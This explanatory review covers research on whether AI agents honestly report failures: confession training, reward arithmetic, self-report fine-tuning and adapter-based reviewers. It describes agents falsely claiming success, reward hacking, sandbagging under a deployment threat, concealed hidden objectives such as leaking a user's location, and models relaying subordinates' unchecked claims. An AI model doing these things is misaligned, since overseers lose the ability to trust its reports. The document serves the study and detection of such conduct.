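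A direct test could use ordinary failures, such as runs in which an agent opened the wrong file. Researchers could change one internal state at a time to find out what each error depended on, then ask both the agent and another model that had read the same log for the cause. If the agent named the right cause in 60 runs out of 100 and the other model in 58, the agent's access to its own states would have added almost nothing.

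## Can a system be trained to report its failures honestly?

An agent that used the wrong sales file may report success because it didn't detect the error, or it may have detected the error and left it out of the report. Training for honesty addresses this kind of concealment but can do little about undetected mistakes, which call for better tests or better access to the model's own states.

### Not knowing and not saying

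A false report rarely shows which of these happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added some code and reported that the tables would now exist before other programs needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had probably believed its report. It re-examined its code only when the user complained, and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

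A direct question can show what a model is able to notice. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026), an independent researcher, gave GPT-5.6 Sol artificial logs in which an agent ran one query and then a broader one whose results never came back. Each log ended with a user's question that only the broader query could answer. When asked whether any tool call had left data missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs. When it only had to answer the user, 73 of 100 answers relied on the first query's results and didn't mention the missing data. Adding "Be honest in your response." cut this to 9, but most answers still used the first query's results and added a caveat.

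The model could therefore detect the gap, but it may not have looked for it when it wrote the 73 answers. Failing to look is different from ignorance or concealment. It also makes the evidence on honesty training harder to interpret, because a model that learns to check its work more carefully will disclose more problems even if it is just as willing to lie.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that the company tried on a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking:

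1. The model answers the user. Its reward for the answer depends on many things at once, including correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed. It assesses whether the answer followed each one and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
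4. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, as if it had counted the words. In the confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had not followed.

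### Why admitting a shortcut should pay

Suppose a model earns one point for writing a program that passes some tests, and its program passes them by a trick. The model earns another point if the judge accepts its confession as honest. The table shows the total reward when the judge is always right.

| | Model admits the trick | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
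| Admission forfeits the point for the program | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

When the model is rewarded separately for its program and its honesty, it gains a point by admitting the trick. If it lost the point for the program by doing so, it would gain nothing overall, and any chance of deceiving the judge would make denial the better choice.

Real judges make mistakes. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and m the chance that it misses a false denial. With separate rewards, admitting is worth 1 + v and denying is worth 1 + m, so honesty has an advantage of

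v − m.

If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions (v = 0.95) and catches every false denial, honesty scores 0.95 points more than lying. If the judge misses half of the false denials, the advantage falls to 0.45 points. If it misses 90% of them and accepts only 80% of true admissions, because admissions are hard to verify, lying scores 0.1 points more than honesty.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that v, the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, will usually be larger than m, the chance that a lie fools it. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating maximises its reward for the answer. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge then has to check one specific claim instead of searching the whole program for faults. Even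 if a lie would fool this judge half the time, an honest report earns more reward as long as the judge accepts over half of the true admissions.

This argument works best for blatant cheating. An agent that merely skipped a check may have little evidence to show the judge, and the judge may not notice if the report omits the skipped check. The argument also holds only if the model can identify what it did. OpenAI trained its model to confess without labels showing which answers had followed the instructions. If the model misclassifies its answer as compliant and the judge makes the same mistake, a false report of success earns the full reward.

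### What the tests of confessions found

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those it had trained on. The test tasks were designed to provoke scheming, hallucination, instruction violations and *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Averaged across these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%.

Read literally, the 4.4% figure is a share of all runs, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of the runs, it failed to report 8.8% of its violations. If it broke instructions in only a tenth of the runs, it failed to report 44%. The figure also leaves out false confessions, where a model reports a violation after complying. OpenAI describes confession errors in general as mostly honest confusion. Barak and colleagues found that when the bad behaviour being tested had not occurred, the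 model usually said so or didn't mention it, even before confession training, which made little difference.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool it with false word counts like those in the chef's letter. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. This supports the claim that confessing can be the easier way to earn the reward, at least when the admission can be checked by counting words. But some of the improvement may have come from the model counting more carefully. Researchers could test this by having the model number every word before it confesses, both at the start and at the end of training.

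Nearly all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. Confession training would therefore probably not have helped much with the coding agents described earlier, which judged failed patches to be sound.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little training data and computing power. It also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, which matters if future models reason less in readable text.

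### Did the training make the model more honest?

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. They had another model judge whether each confession admitted the specific bad behaviour under test. When the behaviour had occurred, the main change was that the model more often said outright that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure.

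That makes confessions more useful, but it is weak evidence of greater honesty. A model that moves from "I may have broken this rule" to "I broke this rule" may have become more thorough or more decisive. To show that training reduces lying, researchers need to start with a model that lies in its confessions. These tests pressure the model to misbehave in its answers, but not necessarily to deny it afterwards.

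On one test, the confessions seemed to get worse. The test measured *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), and the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the deployment rule as its reason. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. But the omission is serious for someone diagnosing the failure, because the confession doesn't explain why the model answered wrongly.

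### Confessions and reasoning traces

Barak and colleagues consider confessions and reasoning traces complementary. Confession training rewards honesty directly, whereas a trace develops in whatever way helps the model with its task. But a confession follows a fixed form, so it may not reveal a kind of problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a trace sometimes does.

Barak and colleagues also compared monitors given confessions with monitors given reasoning traces. In many cases the monitors with confessions did worse, though in some cases confessions helped. Some of the tests asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, and a model can follow a hint without breaking any instruction, in which case it has nothing to confess. They expect tests of reward hacking to give a fairer comparison.

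The confessing model may have an advantage over a separate monitor because it uses the same network that produced the answer and can draw on internal activity from the answer, even if none of it appeared in the text. It is unknown whether this makes confessions more accurate. Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. This comparison resembles the outsider test for privileged access.

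### Asking for a record without training

Another approach is to ask a model to fill in a form, without extra training in reporting failures. In Rocchia's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In two runs on the same 100 logs, it mentioned the missing query results in 29 and 30 of the records. In the other 71 and 70, it wrote that nothing remained open.

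In the second run, all 30 records that mentioned the gap came with answers that also mentioned it. None of the records for the 70 answers that left it out revealed it, so the record gave readers no additional warning.

Rocchia tested one model in one scenario, using a form from a tool he had developed. Claude Opus alone judged both the answers and the records. Unlike a confession, the record was written together with the answer, without special training or a reward for honesty, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. When a model declares that nothing is unresolved, Rocchia recommends checking the log for a query without a result, which would disprove the declaration.

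### Practising on plain mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that lied when questioned. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions from 12 subjects. Each question is paired once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which makes 770 short training conversations. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

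They then gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper. In another, it had to organise a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. The other two tasks involved a tutor that tried to get the user's email address or send the user a suspicious link. The team ran each task 20 times with the hidden objective and 20 times without it, then questioned the model.

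Before the training, the model never admitted a hidden objective when asked the main question. Afterwards, it nearly always did, and it falsely admitted one in at most 1% of cases. The average F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. Li and colleagues also divided each hidden objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The model revealed none of the details before training and 28% to 100% of them afterwards, depending on the task. The trained model still made honest admissions when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had another objective.

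Questions about hidden goals worked best, and questions about harm worked worst, partly because booking an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful. Starting with a choice between two statements and then moving on to open questions worked best for getting the details.

This is stronger evidence against concealment than the confession tests provide, because the untrained model denied its objective under the same conditions. Surprisingly, admissions of plain factual errors also carried over to these very different tasks. But the hidden objective was in the model's instructions, so the model could report it without knowledge of its internal states. An objective learned during training would be harder to report.

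The admissions don't establish what the model did, either. Li and colleagues scored whether it admitted *having* a hidden objective, and it achieved those objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. An investigator would still need the log to learn whether the model had shared the user's location. In the main experiment, the researchers also trained the model on false answers and honest admissions together, so the results don't show whether training on the admissions alone would have had the same effect. If the false answers are necessary, the method is unattractive for a product people rely on for facts.

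### Switching the reviewer off during the work

Confessions and self-report fine-tuning both change the network that does the ordinary work. Keeping the rewards separate doesn't fully prevent side effects, since training on one kind of output can alter others. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off.

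The original model writes its answer with the adapter off. The program then switches the adapter on and inserts an instruction to review the answer. The model writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail. The program removes the review before the conversation continues, so the original model never reads it. Developers can therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the original model more cautious or less capable.

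Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to cheat. It exploited invented biases in a reward model, such as a bias towards country populations in brackets, and further training had taught it to deny doing so. The model cheated in this way in half of the test answers.

| Reviewer | Cheating answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
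| The cheating model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The cheating model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

None of the adapter's training examples contained the invented preferences, yet its reviews often named them. When the team also left out every training topic related to reward hacking, overall accuracy was the same. The adapter apparently gained access to something the model had learned and would otherwise have denied.

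This doesn't show that the reviewer uses the internal states that produced a particular answer. The ordinary Llama had never learned the invented preferences, so it lacked general knowledge that the cheating model had. The most accurate version also reprocesses the whole conversation with the adapter on, which alters the internal states. Dietz and colleagues tried another version that keeps the original states from the answer, but its overall accuracy was 85% to 87%, compared with 96%. The reviewer may therefore rely mostly on learned patterns in how this model tends to cheat, and detect signs of them in the text. Giving it similar answers written by people could test this further.

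The team trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review instructions. The even mix of clean and cheating answers also makes the method look more reliable than it would if cheating were rare, just as frequent failures did for the robot monitors. If 10 of 1,000 answers involved cheating, only about one in six of the reviewer's warnings would be right.

### What agents disclose in ordinary use

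Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim about the agent's work that the record contradicted or didn't support. They did not try to determine whether the agents knew this, so the figure doesn't distinguish concealment from ignorance or failure to check.

They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for example by announcing that something worked when the record didn't show that it did. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem. The sample includes only mistakes that users noticed, so unnoticed ones may follow a different pattern.

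Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and then reported on the result. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, although with so few cases the true error rate for such admissions could be as high as about 13%.

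In some of the nine cases, the model failed to check its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the final version of the file. Ignorance is less likely to explain another case, in which Qwen3.6 received feedback that no citations matched and, one round later, reported that its web-research agent was validated and that all its citations worked.

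Newer models seem to disclose more of their failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, such as false claims that the model had completed an action or verified its work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra. The search test is particularly informative because the testers knew the tool was unavailable, so they didn't have to rely on Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI finds harder to monitor than Sol's.

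These ratios don't show how often Astra misleads people in ordinary use. A fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10%, or 4% versus 1%, and OpenAI warns that the rates on these tasks don't represent normal use. OpenAI also changed several parts of the training, from the initial data to the grading, so the improvement isn't evidence for any one method.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports that the model discloses bad or lazy behaviour substantially more often. But when Anthropic used automated summaries to inspect more than a million training transcripts, it found a surprising number in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on. A model can therefore get better at disclosing bad behaviour and still express more confidence in its answers than it has.

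Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of Anthropic's assessment, pointed to internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. If an agent falsely reports that its tests passed, the model supervising it may repeat the claim in good faith, and training that model to be honest would not correct the error.

A separate check against the record can catch such errors whether or not the agent knew about them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and look for evidence in the preceding log. On 419 reports, it reached a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93%, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. But the researchers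 couldn't resolve 56 of the 395 disputed claims they originally collected, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.
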